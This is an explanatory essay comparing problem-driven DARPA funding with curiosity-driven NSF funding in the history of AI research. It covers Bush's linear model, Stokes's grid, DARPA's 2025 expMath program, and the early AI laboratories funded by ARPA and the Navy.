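# Problem-driven and curiosity-driven funding in the history of AI research

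## Two ways of paying for research

Funders of scientific research work in two main ways. In problem-driven funding, the funder chooses a problem and researchers propose ways to solve it. In curiosity-driven funding, researchers choose the question and the funder judges the proposal or the person. Since the 1950s, both have paid for work in artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to build machines that can do things for which people need intelligence. In the United States, the best-known problem-driven funder is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the Department of Defense. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, mostly lets researchers choose the question. People who run and study such agencies disagree about which approach yields more fundamental discoveries, which in AI are the methods, principles and results that later work across several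 tasks came to depend on.

Suppose an official wants a machine that can follow spoken orders. The official could publish the requirement, with a vocabulary and an acceptable error rate, and pay several teams to meet it however they like. The official then knows what counts as success and can tell within a few years whether a team has achieved it. Alternatively, the official could ask linguists and engineers what they would most like to find out, and fund the best proposals. That research may produce nothing, or a theory of grammar rather than the machine.

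From the start, NSF normally funded research proposed by the scientists who meant to do it. In the year to June 1952, it made 96 grants averaging $11,156 each, according to its *Support of Basic Research in the Sciences* (1952). The agency had no "specific program goals", and its staff thought it unwise even to attempt specifications for basic research, which "cannot be bought by the gross or the pound". DARPA, by contrast, pays researchers "to achieve results toward identified goals, not to pursue science per se", according to *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* (Bonvillian, Van Atta and Windham, 2019). Its program managers, who design the programs and pick the teams, are supposed to stay open to competing approaches.

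### Bush's case and the linear model

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War, made the best-known American argument for letting researchers choose their own problems. His office worked on wartime problems on a scale new to American science. According to Blevins (2020) in *NSF and postwar US science*, it spent nearly half a billion dollars through 2,300 contracts and coordinated the research behind radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb. In November 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Bush how the government could go on aiding research in peacetime, and Bush delivered his answer the following July.

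Bush (1945), in *Science—the Endless Frontier*, defined basic research as research "performed without thought of practical ends", which yields general knowledge of nature and its laws. Applied research supplies complete answers to particular practical problems. For example, finding out why some materials conduct electricity only under certain conditions is basic research, and using the answer to build a smaller radio is applied research. The two differ in motive but hardly in method. J. J. Carty, a vice-president of the telephone company AT&T, made this point in the 1920s, saying that scientists conduct both kinds "in exactly the same manner" (quoted in Godin, 2009, *The Making of Science, Technology…*).

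Bush argued that basic research needed public money because new products rest on new principles, which basic research supplies as "scientific capital". Nobody can predict which inquiries will prove useful, but some fraction of them will. Companies will not pay for enough of this work, because it is essentially noncommercial. Universities would do it, but they were falling behind. Between 1930 and 1940, research spending by industry and government, nearly all of it applied, rose from $140 million to $309 million, while spending in colleges and universities rose only from $20 million to $31 million. The war had also ravaged Europe, from which Americans had taken much of their basic science. Bush proposed a federal program costing about $10 million at the outset and perhaps $50 million a year after five years.

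Because results are unpredictable, funders have good reason to spread money widely. Unpredictability is a weaker reason for letting scientists choose their own questions, since a funder could also spread money over many problems of its own choosing. Bush observed that important discoveries often come from experiments "undertaken with very different purposes in mind", but those purposes can be practical. The better argument for freedom in the 1945 text is that new knowledge tends to challenge current beliefs and practices, and universities at their best protect the people who pursue it from convention and commercial pressure.

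The "linear model" of innovation came from this reasoning. In this model, basic research leads to applied research, then to development (turning a result into a usable product or process), and finally to production and wide use. Scholars dispute how much of the model is Bush's. Godin finds only the first link, from basic to applied research, in the 1945 report and credits the full chain to industrialists, consultants and business schools, with help from economists. Government statisticians then counted research money under the same headings, which Godin thinks is why the model lasted. Laird (2020) argues in *Sticky Policies, Dysfunctional Systems* that Bush knew the model was far too simple but embraced it because it gave politicians a reason to pay for untargeted research.

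Godin has the better case about what Bush's text says, but NSF's staff soon supplied what Bush had left out. *The Second Annual Report of the National Science Foundation* (1952) lists basic research, applied research and development in order and adds that "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding", as quoted in Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear*. The report also asserts that great advances in science "have seldom come primarily from applied or programmatic research", where programmatic means work toward a goal that somebody has set. The staff offered no count to support this, and they were asking for a bigger budget. Still, it is a claim about history, and the history of AI is one place to check it.

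The linear model is still influential. Darío Gil, then chair of the National Science Board, which governs NSF, described in the board's *Connected Horizons* (2024) a common "mental model" in which the government funds basic research at universities and industry does the rest. A 2026 White House report rejected the linear model.

### How NSF and ARPA came to be

Bush wanted a single foundation, largely free of political control, to support basic research, including military and medical research. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia wanted an agency that would direct research to national needs and give a wider range of people a say in it. The two sides fought for five years over patents, the social sciences, the geographic spread of the money and, above all, who would be in charge. President Harry Truman vetoed one bill to create the foundation because its director would not have answered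 to him.

Truman signed the *National Science Foundation Act of 1950*, a compromise, on 10 May 1950. It directed the new agency "to initiate and support basic scientific research" and gave the president the power to appoint its director. By then the Atomic Energy Commission, the National Institutes of Health and the armed services had taken over much of the work Bush had intended for it. Congress gave NSF $225,000 for its first year. Blevins notes that the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission held 90% of the $1 billion federal research and development budget.

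Both kinds of funding grew after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Congress nearly tripled NSF's budget, to $132.9 million for fiscal year 1959. In 1958 the Eisenhower administration created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which was renamed DARPA in 1972 and was called ARPA again from 1993 to 1996. Its first assignments were space, missile defense and detecting nuclear tests, but the space work soon went to NASA, the new civilian agency. ARPA's broader mission was to keep the United States ahead in military technology and prevent technological surprise. It had no laboratories of its own and did not work to the existing requirements of the army, navy or air force.

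That freedom from existing requirements affected what ARPA could fund. A military service that needs a better radio can order one, but ARPA's business was research. Eberhardt Rechtin, a former director, held that research involves unknowns and so may not work, whereas a project with little or no risk of failing is development. Bonvillian (2019), in *The Connected Science Model for Innovation*, regards the agency as the main successor to Bush's wartime organization, in which small teams formed around a challenge such as radar and took fundamental findings through to prototypes and production. If that is right, Bush shaped both traditions, since he ran the organization that served as the model for problem-driven funding and also wrote the manifesto for curiosity-driven funding.

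Neither agency has funded only its usual kind of research. In 1952, NSF was already giving special attention to engineering projects that might stretch or replace scarce strategic materials, and in 1968 Congress added applied research to its powers, as NSF notes in an account of its mission.

### Stokes's two questions

Research driven by a practical problem can be basic, so the split between curiosity-driven and problem-driven funding does not match the split between basic and applied research. In *Completing the Bush Model*, the political scientist Donald Stokes objected to the usual picture of a single line with basic research at one end and applied research at the other. Louis Pasteur, who did much to found microbiology, would belong at both ends. He wanted a fundamental understanding of disease and fermentation, and he studied them in spoiling wine, sick silkworms and rabid animals because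 people needed the spoilage and sickness to stop.

Stokes replaced the line with two separate questions about any piece of research. Does it seek fundamental understanding? Do considerations of use inspire it?

| | Use does not inspire the work | Use inspires the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research: Niels Bohr on the structure of the atom | Use-inspired basic research: Pasteur on microbes |
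| **Does not seek it** | A box that Stokes left unnamed, while remarking that it is not empty | Pure applied research: Thomas Edison on electric lighting |

Edison's example in the grid also shows how a practical goal can lead a researcher to miss a discovery. One night he heated a filament in a vacuum, saw an unexpected electrical effect, wrote it in a notebook and went back to making lamps. Stokes cites the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's suggestion that Edison might have shared the credit for discovering the electron if he had thought a little more about what the effect meant. Irving Langmuir also worked with industrial hardware, but he became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components made at General Electric. He worked out their physics, won a Nobel Prize and laid the basis for valuable company patents. In his case the technology came before the science, the reverse of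 the linear model. Because Stokes chose these cases by hand, they show that use-inspired basic research exists and can be very good, but not how often it happens.

The grid sorts research by its aims, while "problem-driven" and "curiosity-driven" sort it by who picked the question, so a project's place in one classification doesn't determine its place in the other. ARPA's missile defense program began with a problem that no scientist had chosen out of curiosity, yet Bonvillian and colleagues list extensive research into atmospheric phenomena among its activities, because picking out a warhead requires knowing what the air does around it. A scientist with an open grant may use it to work on a better battery. We therefore can't judge how deep the research went just from knowing that a funder set the problem.

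### Three decisions and a test

People arguing about research funding often fail to distinguish who pays, who chooses the problem and who chooses the method. An army that buys trucks to a detailed specification does all three. In problem-driven funding, the funder chooses the problem but leaves most of the choice of method to the researchers. In curiosity-driven funding, the researchers choose both, and the funder decides only whether to fund the work.

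The wartime penicillin effort was of the middle kind. The government wanted the drug in quantity and coordinated the work, but Bush insisted that it had "not dictated how the work should be done within any cooperating institution". The source of the money is an even poorer guide to who chose the research questions. Stokes recounts that a *Fortune* reporter at a 1948 meeting of the American Physical Society found that the Office of Naval Research had supported 80% of the papers. That figure doesn't show whether the Navy or the physicists chose the questions. For many of AI's early laboratories, which also ran on military money, who chose the questions matters more than who paid.

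Four questions therefore apply to every case in the history of AI:

1. Who paid?
2. Who chose the question, the funder or the researcher?
3. Was the result what the funder had asked for?
4. Did later AI work come to depend on it?

The third question is there because a program can miss its target and still produce a method that everyone uses. Such a program is much stronger evidence that the money helped than that the target did. The fourth question excludes impressive demonstrations that nobody built on. Langmuir's case, though outside AI, illustrates how the answers can diverge. General Electric paid for the work, Langmuir's own fascination supplied the question, and the result was both a fundamental advance in physical chemistry and a commercial asset. It is harder to say whether the company had asked for any of it.

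The test has limits, and some of them bias it toward one side. Funding is often mixed. Even NSF's first grants supplemented salaries that the universities paid, and a laboratory may hold money from several agencies at once. A researcher and an official may also both shape the choice of question, as when the researcher persuades the official to announce a problem the researcher already wanted to work on.

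The delay between research and its use also makes it hard to judge how well funding worked. Bush credited wartime medical advances to a backlog of basic research done before the war, so a historian who looks only at wartime contracts will miss whoever funded that research. Later work has had little time to build on a discovery made last year, however good it is.

Failures are the hardest to see. NSF received $13.3 million worth of proposals in the year to June 1952 and had approved $1.1 million worth by the end of that year. Its staff believed that the shortage of money had kept many able scientists from applying, and what those scientists would have found is unknown. Small grants that come to nothing also tend to go unnoticed, whereas a program with a published target fails publicly, which may make problem-driven funding look worse than it is. The difference in budgets has the opposite effect.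 An agency with a hundred times the money should appear in the history of more discoveries, whatever its method, so any count of discoveries has to be compared with what each funder spent.

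## How DARPA sets a problem and how NSF chooses a grant

At DARPA, a program manager usually chooses the problem. Program managers are scientists or engineers who join the agency for three to five years and then go back to a university, a company or the military. At NSF, the researcher chooses the question, and a panel from the researcher's own discipline judges it. Most other differences between the agencies follow from this one, but people at both have more discretion than the formal procedures suggest.

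### A DARPA program from idea to contract

DARPA program managers typically arrive with a specific technology they want to develop. They often spend a year or more exploring it before inviting proposals, according to *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding* (Piore, Colatat and Reynolds, 2015). They read, visit leading researchers and hold meetings where people debate different approaches. They also ask military officers what the armed services may need. The manager then designs a program, a set of projects with common technical goals and a deadline. Windham (2019) explains in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* that only the heads of the manager's office and of the agency have to approve it.

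To win their approval, the manager should be able to answer eight questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, wrote for the purpose. Cheney and Van Atta (2019), in *DARPA’s Process for Creating New Programs*, give the full list, which in slightly different words is:

1. What are you trying to do, in plain language?
2. How do people do it today, and what limits them?
3. What is new about your approach, and why should it work?
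4. Who cares, and what would success change?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which midterm and final "exams" will show whether it has worked?

The list requires a manager to defend an approach as well as a problem, so by the time DARPA announces the problem, somebody there usually has a view about how to solve it.

Next, the manager publishes a broad agency announcement, which states the problem and invites proposals. Experts inside and outside government review the proposals, but the manager decides which to fund. Many programs fund several teams, either to try rival approaches or to develop different parts of the technology. The teams meet regularly to report on their own work and comment on each other's.

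It is hard to tell how much the manager's judgment changes the outcome at DARPA, because the agency has let very few scholars see its records. The evidence is better for ARPA-E, a Department of Energy agency that Congress modeled on DARPA. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes research showing that about half of the projects ARPA-E funded between 2009 and 2015 had review scores too low to win funding by ranking alone. ARPA-E works under closer political scrutiny than DARPA and makes more use of outside reviews, so DARPA's managers may well depart further from what a panel would have chosen.

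DARPA usually funds research through contracts rather than grants. The contracts include milestones, which managers often deliberately set beyond what anyone can achieve. When a team misses one, it has to explain why, and the manager may decide that the target was wrong and change it. Military auditors join these discussions, and MIT researchers told Piore and colleagues that the auditors knew a surprising amount about the technical work. But unrealistic targets also let DARPA end a contract for almost any reason, since the team has usually missed a target. Some of the researchers believed that Tony Tether, who ran the agency from 2001 to 2009, had ended contracts to save money when nothing was wrong with the research.

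DARPA's management has varied by director. Azoulay and colleagues write that in the 1960s and 1990s the agency tended to issue broad announcements and back good people, whereas the directors Heilmeier and Tether insisted on "go/no-go" reviews, which ended projects that missed their milestones. The idea for a program may come from its manager, but a director may also recruit someone to carry out a plan, and Congress or the White House may press for one. Cheney and Van Atta studied nine programs, and several of the people they interviewed considered their own program atypical.

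DARPA's stealth aircraft program, one of the nine, shows how easily a manager who chooses which companies compete can overlook a good one. The program grew out of a suggestion that Chuck Myers, a Pentagon official, made in 1974 to Robert Moore, the deputy head of a DARPA office. Moore told a newly recruited program manager to approach aircraft companies directly. DARPA left out Lockheed, which it did not think of as a maker of tactical aircraft. Lockheed heard about the project and offered to take part without pay, and by the summer of 1975 it was one of only two companies with a credible design.

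### An NSF proposal from idea to grant

A researcher seeking an NSF grant first picks a division of the agency to apply to, nearly always the one for the discipline in which the researcher trained. Piore and colleagues described the rest of the process as it stood in 2015. NSF holds competitions on a published schedule. A panel from the discipline ranks the proposals, and NSF funds them from the top down until the money runs out. Winners send in few reports, and nobody makes much effort to hold them to their original plan.

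Program officers, NSF's counterparts to DARPA's managers, can change the panel's ranking. To fund a proposal that the panel ranked too low for funding, an officer writes a memorandum, usually arguing that the discipline needs the work, and asks a supervisor to agree. Piore and colleagues and most of the researchers they interviewed had not expected officers to have so much discretion. NSF trains new officers in the procedure, which suggests that it wants them to use it, though they may not do so often. Officers also have a reason to keep quiet about it, because they don't have to justify the result to rejected applicants if the panel appears to have decided everything.

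The discretion of NSF's officers need not lead to bolder choices. NSF recruits them from the disciplines they fund, and they tend to share the panels' standards. About half are on leave from universities for one to three years. When interviewers raised the complaint that NSF cares too much about feasibility, one officer defended feasibility at length as a principle of good science.

An MIT researcher who had served on NSF's peer review panels insisted that the same reviewers could pick out risky and original work perfectly well if NSF told them to. Critics often blame peer review itself for NSF's caution. The researcher's view is one person's opinion, but NSF could easily test it by giving the same panel different instructions.

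NSF also runs programs on particular scientific and policy problems, outside its usual disciplines. One of them funded the study by Piore and colleagues.

### How researchers use the two agencies

Piore and colleagues interviewed 22 MIT faculty members and a group of current or former officials. They give the number of officials as 12, but their breakdown by agency adds up to 27. All the faculty members enjoyed the intellectual side of working with DARPA. At its meetings they got to know people from other disciplines, companies and government laboratories, and several said that this had changed the direction of their research. DARPA's awards were also larger, and laboratories could use them to buy expensive equipment that they went on using for other work.

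Researchers found NSF dull. They considered writing proposals a chore and serving on panels a duty, and rejected applicants learned little about what they had done wrong. But an NSF grant was a safe way to support a doctoral student for the several years a degree takes, whereas DARPA might end a contract in the middle of a thesis. After this happened to them, several researchers began to get their funding from more agencies. DARPA also demanded reports, often every three months, which was particularly hard on people doing basic science because they frequently had no results by then.

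The researchers had their own interests and fitted them to whichever agency was paying. Many thought NSF wanted so much evidence of feasibility that they had to do much of the research before proposing it. So some asked NSF to fund work already underway and used the money to start something new, which became their next proposal. With DARPA, the opportunity to pursue their own interests came earlier, while a manager was still designing the program and looking for people to talk to.

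Because of these habits, the paperwork alone can mislead a historian about who chose a question. An NSF grant may have paid for new work that no panel had seen, in which case the researcher was even freer than the procedure implies. At DARPA, the problem may have begun as a performer's own idea.

The interviews are probably biased in DARPA's favor. The agency refused to give Piore and colleagues the data or names they needed to draw a random sample, so they relied on MIT contacts and on people those contacts recommended. The DARPA managers they interviewed had all left the agency, and most of the researchers had received its money. People whom DARPA had turned down might have been less enthusiastic, and a laboratory at a poorer university might not have survived losing a contract. The same project found that DARPA awards at MIT led to patents and startups more often than NSF awards did, but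 patents and startups don't measure fundamental discovery.

### Managers as builders of networks

Erica Fuchs, who studies technology policy at Carnegie Mellon University, interviewed DARPA managers and argued in 2010 that they influence technology largely by building networks of researchers. One manager told her, "You get communities together that don't naturally talk." According to a summary of the argument by Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, managers find people who work on related problems without knowing each other, bring them together, and use contracts to keep them in touch.

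Phech Colatat, who co-wrote the MIT interview study, found some support for this in records of inventions. MIT researchers with DARPA money were more likely to work with new collaborators than those with money from other agencies. DARPA may have caused this, or it may prefer researchers who already like working with new people.

Piore and colleagues compare the DARPA manager to the host of a cocktail party, who invites the guests, introduces them and changes the subject when conversation flags. NSF, by contrast, mostly supports existing communities, the academic disciplines. DARPA draws on the people and ideas that NSF's grants help to sustain, so an earlier NSF grant may deserve some of the credit when a DARPA program succeeds.

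If Fuchs is right, a DARPA program can be worthwhile even if it misses every target, because the researchers may go on working together after it ends. DARPA's managers soon leave, and consulting firms that have worked with the agency for years train the new managers and advise them throughout their time there. Piore and colleagues suspect that this makes much of DARPA's famous flexibility an illusion.

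### Where the DARPA model fits

Azoulay and colleagues think that DARPA's way of working suits only some kinds of research. The work has to serve a mission with measurable goals. High-energy physics is a poor fit, and so is trying to understand the human brain, because nobody can measure progress toward that understanding. The technology should also be young, meaning that it exists but few people have explored it and it could get much better. Finally, there should be something that stops private companies from developing it themselves, such as secrecy in defense or the cost of building a first plant in energy.

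They place this kind of research in Edison's quadrant of Stokes's grid, as applied research on immature technology. In their view, agencies like DARPA don't seek fundamental understanding for its own sake, though a project may produce some. That may describe the agency's aims better than those of the researchers it funds. A researcher can take a contract to build a machine mainly out of interest in the theory behind it, and Stokes's grid has no rule for classifying research when the funder and the researcher have different aims.

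The model also depends heavily on how good its managers are. Azoulay and colleagues point out that managers have great freedom and leave within a few years, so whether a program succeeds may not affect their next job.

### A program on AI for mathematics

In the spring of 2025, DARPA invited proposals for expMath, a program to develop an AI "collaborator" that would make mathematics advance faster "by orders of magnitude" (*Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)*, 2025).

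DARPA blamed the slow pace of mathematics mainly on the difficulty of finding and proving lemmas, the smaller statements that mathematicians combine to prove a difficult theorem. Finding good lemmas takes experience and a lot of work. Proving them is slow too, and errors are easy to miss. Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's last theorem had a gap that took more than a year to repair. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but translating ordinary mathematical writing into Lean was very difficult.

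DARPA therefore divided the program into two technical areas. Teams in the first would build systems that propose lemmas and translate between ordinary mathematical language and a formal one. Teams in the second would design the tests, and no organization could work in both areas. DARPA suggested removing a lemma from a research paper and testing whether a system could supply it, state it formally, prove it and explain the proof in ordinary language. The test designers had to make sure that some of the lemmas were not in the systems' training data.

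The program was to last 36 months, with an evaluation every six months and January 1, 2026 as the start date for budgeting. DARPA wanted systems that could correctly predict and prove lemmas in 90% of the test problems and solve them 100 times faster than a graduate student working by hand. It would judge the test designers by how precisely they could measure progress for a given amount of resources.

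The tests had to cover three fields, and DARPA paired each with a famous open problem. It paired partial differential equations with the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for smooth fluid flow can break down. It paired number theory with the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and computational complexity with P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.

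The answers in DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) help to show how much the agency left to the applicants:

| | What DARPA decided | What applicants could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Pure mathematics based on proofs | Which kinds of problem to work on |
| Technology | Systems that find lemmas and translate proofs | Which AI models and training methods to use |
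| Data | Separate teams test the systems on data of their own | Where to find training data |
| Terms | No grants, and no planned cut in the number of teams partway through | The size of the team and its budget |

DARPA wanted an AI collaborator for mathematicians, but it told applicants that its tests would focus on fully automated systems. It did not plan to study how mathematicians and AI work together, and it needed human subjects only to show that the AI was faster.

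DARPA chose 13 university-based teams on March 21, 2026, according to UCLA, whose team received a $5 million contract. A joint team from the University of Maryland and MIT received $2.6 million (Brachfeld, 2026, *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI*). The NYU team planned to automate translation into Lean from LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use for their papers. Experts needed between a day and several weeks to translate a single page by hand.

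Eight months later, AI companies had solved two of the three famous problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, gives a proof that the equations can break down in finite time, and the company also published a version in Lean. The work took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's Claude models.

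Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in papers and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. Problems were solved at 39 to 96 times the average rate for 1975 to 2025, depending on their rank. Binder estimates that the computing for the Navier–Stokes proof cost about $2.7 million, close to the Maryland team's entire award. For nine more-typical problems, the average was $110.

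DARPA had asked for mathematics to advance orders of magnitude faster, and by Binder's count it was doing so before the expMath teams had completed their first year. The results don't settle whether any system meets the 90% target, since supplying missing lemmas across ordinary papers and textbooks is a different test from solving famous problems. DARPA also wrote in its announcement that improved understanding, "not mere technical correctness", moves mathematics forward. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, Brune and van Erven (2026) argue that finding proofs is no longer the main bottleneck and that mathematicians should now concentrate on digesting results, explaining them and exploring the mathematics around them. The program may still be useful for this work, since systems that find reusable lemmas and explain proofs in ordinary language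 would make results easier to understand.

In early 2025, expMath seemed to meet Azoulay and colleagues' conditions. Its goals were measurable, the technology was young, and DARPA thought existing efforts were aiming at high-school olympiad problems rather than professional mathematics. By the end of 2026, it was clear that companies needed no public money to reach that level. They had spent billions of dollars on models for coding and other paid work, and Binder regards the models' skill at mathematics as "largely a side effect". DARPA had taken a year to go from announcing the program to having teams, which is reasonable for most technologies but was too slow for this one.

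### Can a funder set a problem without choosing a method?

DARPA's announcement for expMath let applicants "use any technical approach". But it also accused the technology industry of avoiding the problem of abstraction "in favor of purely statistical approaches", and said that progress would have to go beyond the statistical approaches in current language models. It told applicants to build on existing successes in automated theorem proving. A proposal simply to train a larger language model would have been within the rules, but it would probably have struggled to win a contract.

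The suggested test also favored a method. To pass, a system has to produce the lemma the evaluators removed, or something equivalent. A system that reached the theorem by an entirely different route could fail, even if its proof were correct and shorter.

DARPA was partly right about the method. Formal proof became important, and Binder gathered cost data on Lean versions of 49 results. But the systems that solved the problems were developed from the language models DARPA had thought inadequate.

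DARPA expresses a similar preference in MATHBAC, a 2026 solicitation about how AI agents communicate and coordinate. It describes current methods as "ad hoc, trial-and-error processes" and compares them to Edison's way of working. It concedes that they have had notable successes but wants a mathematical foundation for them.

A funder can have good reasons to favor a method. If nearly everyone is following one approach, public money may do more good by supporting a neglected one. When it does, a historian has to credit or blame the funder for part of the method as well as the problem. The wording of the target can also favor a method. An official who asks for a machine that follows spoken orders with few errors leaves the engineering open, whereas one who asks for a machine that parses sentences by the rules of grammar has already chosen part of the design. NSF's panels can also narrow the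 choice of method when they reject an approach because nobody has yet shown that it is feasible.

### Military purposes and open research

Some critics of military funding object to the problems themselves. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied Department of Defense grant solicitations from 2007 to 2023, mainly those for AI researchers. They argue that calls for basic research draw academics into a war-fighting agenda. Officials praise the progress of a military technology, then cite a remaining problem to justify more research. A computer scientist can then work on an interesting technical question without thinking much about the weapon it may serve. The critics add that researchers also help to set the agenda.

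Defenders can reply that much of this research is open and widely useful, and expMath is a good example. It covers only pure mathematics, and DARPA strongly encouraged applicants to release their software under open-source licenses and work in public repositories. In an article about the program, DARPA also suggested that it could help fields from materials science to fluid dynamics and give more people access to advanced mathematics. A better tool for writing proofs would be just as useful to a mathematician who wants nothing to do with the military.

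But this doesn't fully answer the criticism. DARPA judged expMath proposals partly by what they would contribute to national security. Its list of hard problems that better mathematics might solve began with factoring semiprimes (products of two primes) faster. Much of the world's encryption is secure only because very large semiprimes are so hard to factor. Publishing the research gives everyone access to it, including the military, but a defense agency still decided which questions the academics would work on.

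Still, a military justification in an announcement is weak evidence that the research will end up in a weapon. Piore and colleagues remarked that much of what DARPA supports is so far from the battlefield that they thought someone could find a military use for almost any technology. A researcher deciding whether to apply would learn more from what the teams have to deliver and how DARPA will test it. The expMath teams, for example, have to supply lemmas missing from papers and textbooks, a much less directly military task than picking out vehicles in drone footage.

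## Open-ended money for the first AI laboratories, 1955 to 1969

In the 1960s, ARPA gave a few AI laboratories large sums for several years at a time and left researchers much freedom in how to spend them. This was close to curiosity-driven funding, although the agency is now famous for problem-driven funding. The broad agency announcement did not exist yet. Gilliam (2025), in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*, traces it to a 1984 law that opened far more of the agency's contracts to formal competition. Before ARPA began funding AI, a foundation, the Air Force and the Navy had already paid for the first results on similarly loose terms.

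### Who paid for the first results

In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of research on thinking machines. He wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories. It contains the first known use of the term "artificial intelligence". The four conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted ten people to spend two months on questions such as how a computer could use language, how artificial neurons could form concepts, and how to measure the amount of calculation a problem needs.

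McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500. Robert Morison, the foundation's director for biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks and called it "a modest gamble", according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Morison also got the organizers to invite a wider range of people, but the organizers still chose the questions. IBM, Bell Laboratories and RAND, a research organization set up to serve the Air Force, supported the researchers they sent. The workshop gave the field a name and brought its future leaders together. The Logic Theorist, a program developed elsewhere, was the most important result presented there.

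Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had met at RAND, where Newell worked and Simon was a consultant. With the programmer J. C. Shaw, they wrote the Logic Theorist to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. The program used heuristics, rules of thumb that are quick but sometimes fail, to imitate how a skilled person looks for a proof. Most programming at the time was for arithmetic, so they also developed a language for handling lists of symbols. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Air Force provided the computer and, through RAND, nearly all the money. But the Air Force does not seem to have asked for a theorem prover, and Newell and Simon wanted to understand human problem solving.

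The terms at MIT were even looser. In the late 1950s McCarthy and Minsky, both assistant professors there, made a spoken agreement with Jerome Wiesner, who ran a laboratory that depended on military money. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return, they agreed to help supervise six mathematics graduate students the laboratory was already supporting. In 1958 McCarthy began work there on LISP, which became the main programming language of AI research.

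The Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify images. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, devised it in 1957 as a simplified model of the brain. It had 400 light sensors, which fed 512 intermediate units through fixed and largely random connections. These in turn fed eight output units through connections with adjustable strengths, or weights. An output unit fired if

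w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ θ,

where each v is a signal from an intermediate unit, each w is the weight on its connection, and θ is a threshold. Whenever the machine put an image in the wrong class, it adjusted the weights to correct the error. Mathematicians soon proved that if some setting of the weights would classify all the images correctly, the machine would find one after a limited number of mistakes.

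At a press conference in 1958, ONR and Rosenblatt showed a simulation of the perceptron learning to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field. It was correct in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that the perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped. It could not have learned to tell squares from triangles of about the same size if they appeared in random positions.

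The perceptron's learning rule lasted much longer than the publicity. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) identifies it as a case of the stochastic gradient method, which adjusts a model a little after each example or small batch of examples and is still the standard way to train machine-learning systems. The perceptron is therefore a fundamental discovery. Its funding was curiosity-driven, even though it came from a military office, because Rosenblatt chose the question and ONR at the time had a reputation for not worrying much about applications.

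### Licklider's office

ARPA set up its Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962, after President John F. Kennedy had called for better command and control, the systems through which leaders follow events and direct their forces. Jack Ruina, ARPA's director, wanted the office to work on basic problems in computing that would eventually help improve these systems. He chose the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to run it and left him largely alone, since missile defense took up most of Ruina's time.

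Licklider had described his aim in a 1960 paper, "Man-Computer Symbiosis". He wanted people and computers to work together on creative tasks, at a time when most people thought of computers as calculating machines. That would require computers that responded while a person was using them and, as Bonvillian and colleagues note, networks to connect them. He thought artificial intelligence might come later. He persuaded other researchers to share his aim and picked Ivan Sutherland as his successor. Robert Taylor, who took over in 1966, also kept to this aim.

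The office did not use peer review. An official might telephone a researcher, and if they agreed on a project, the proposal was "essentially approved before it came through the door", according to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whom Gilliam quotes. Licklider also sought out researchers. Edward Feigenbaum told Aspray in a recorded interview that Licklider came to Berkeley, where Feigenbaum was teaching, and approached him about setting up an AI project.

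Taylor thought researchers working alone could find money elsewhere, and he could not remember ever funding one. The office supported teams, often through contracts lasting several years, so graduate students could count on being paid until they finished their degrees. Some MIT researchers later lost DARPA contracts in the middle of a student's thesis.

The office had $15 million to spend in 1965, far more than ONR had for computing. One of its main projects was Project MAC at MIT, which received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. The National Research Council puts the project's annual budget at $2.3 million and says that about a third went to AI "with few specific objectives". A third is roughly $770,000 a year. In the same history, the council also mentions $1 million for MIT's AI laboratory through Project MAC, enough for about 16 months at that rate.

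McCarthy moved to Stanford and founded an AI laboratory there. In 1965 ARPA increased Stanford's allocation enough for it to buy better computers and start five large team projects. Carnegie Tech, where Newell and Simon worked, at first received far less funding than the other two, according to Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, but it had substantial ARPA support by the 1970s. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. These were still small sums by military standards. SAGE, the Air Force's computerized air-defense network, cost $8 billion to $12 billion.

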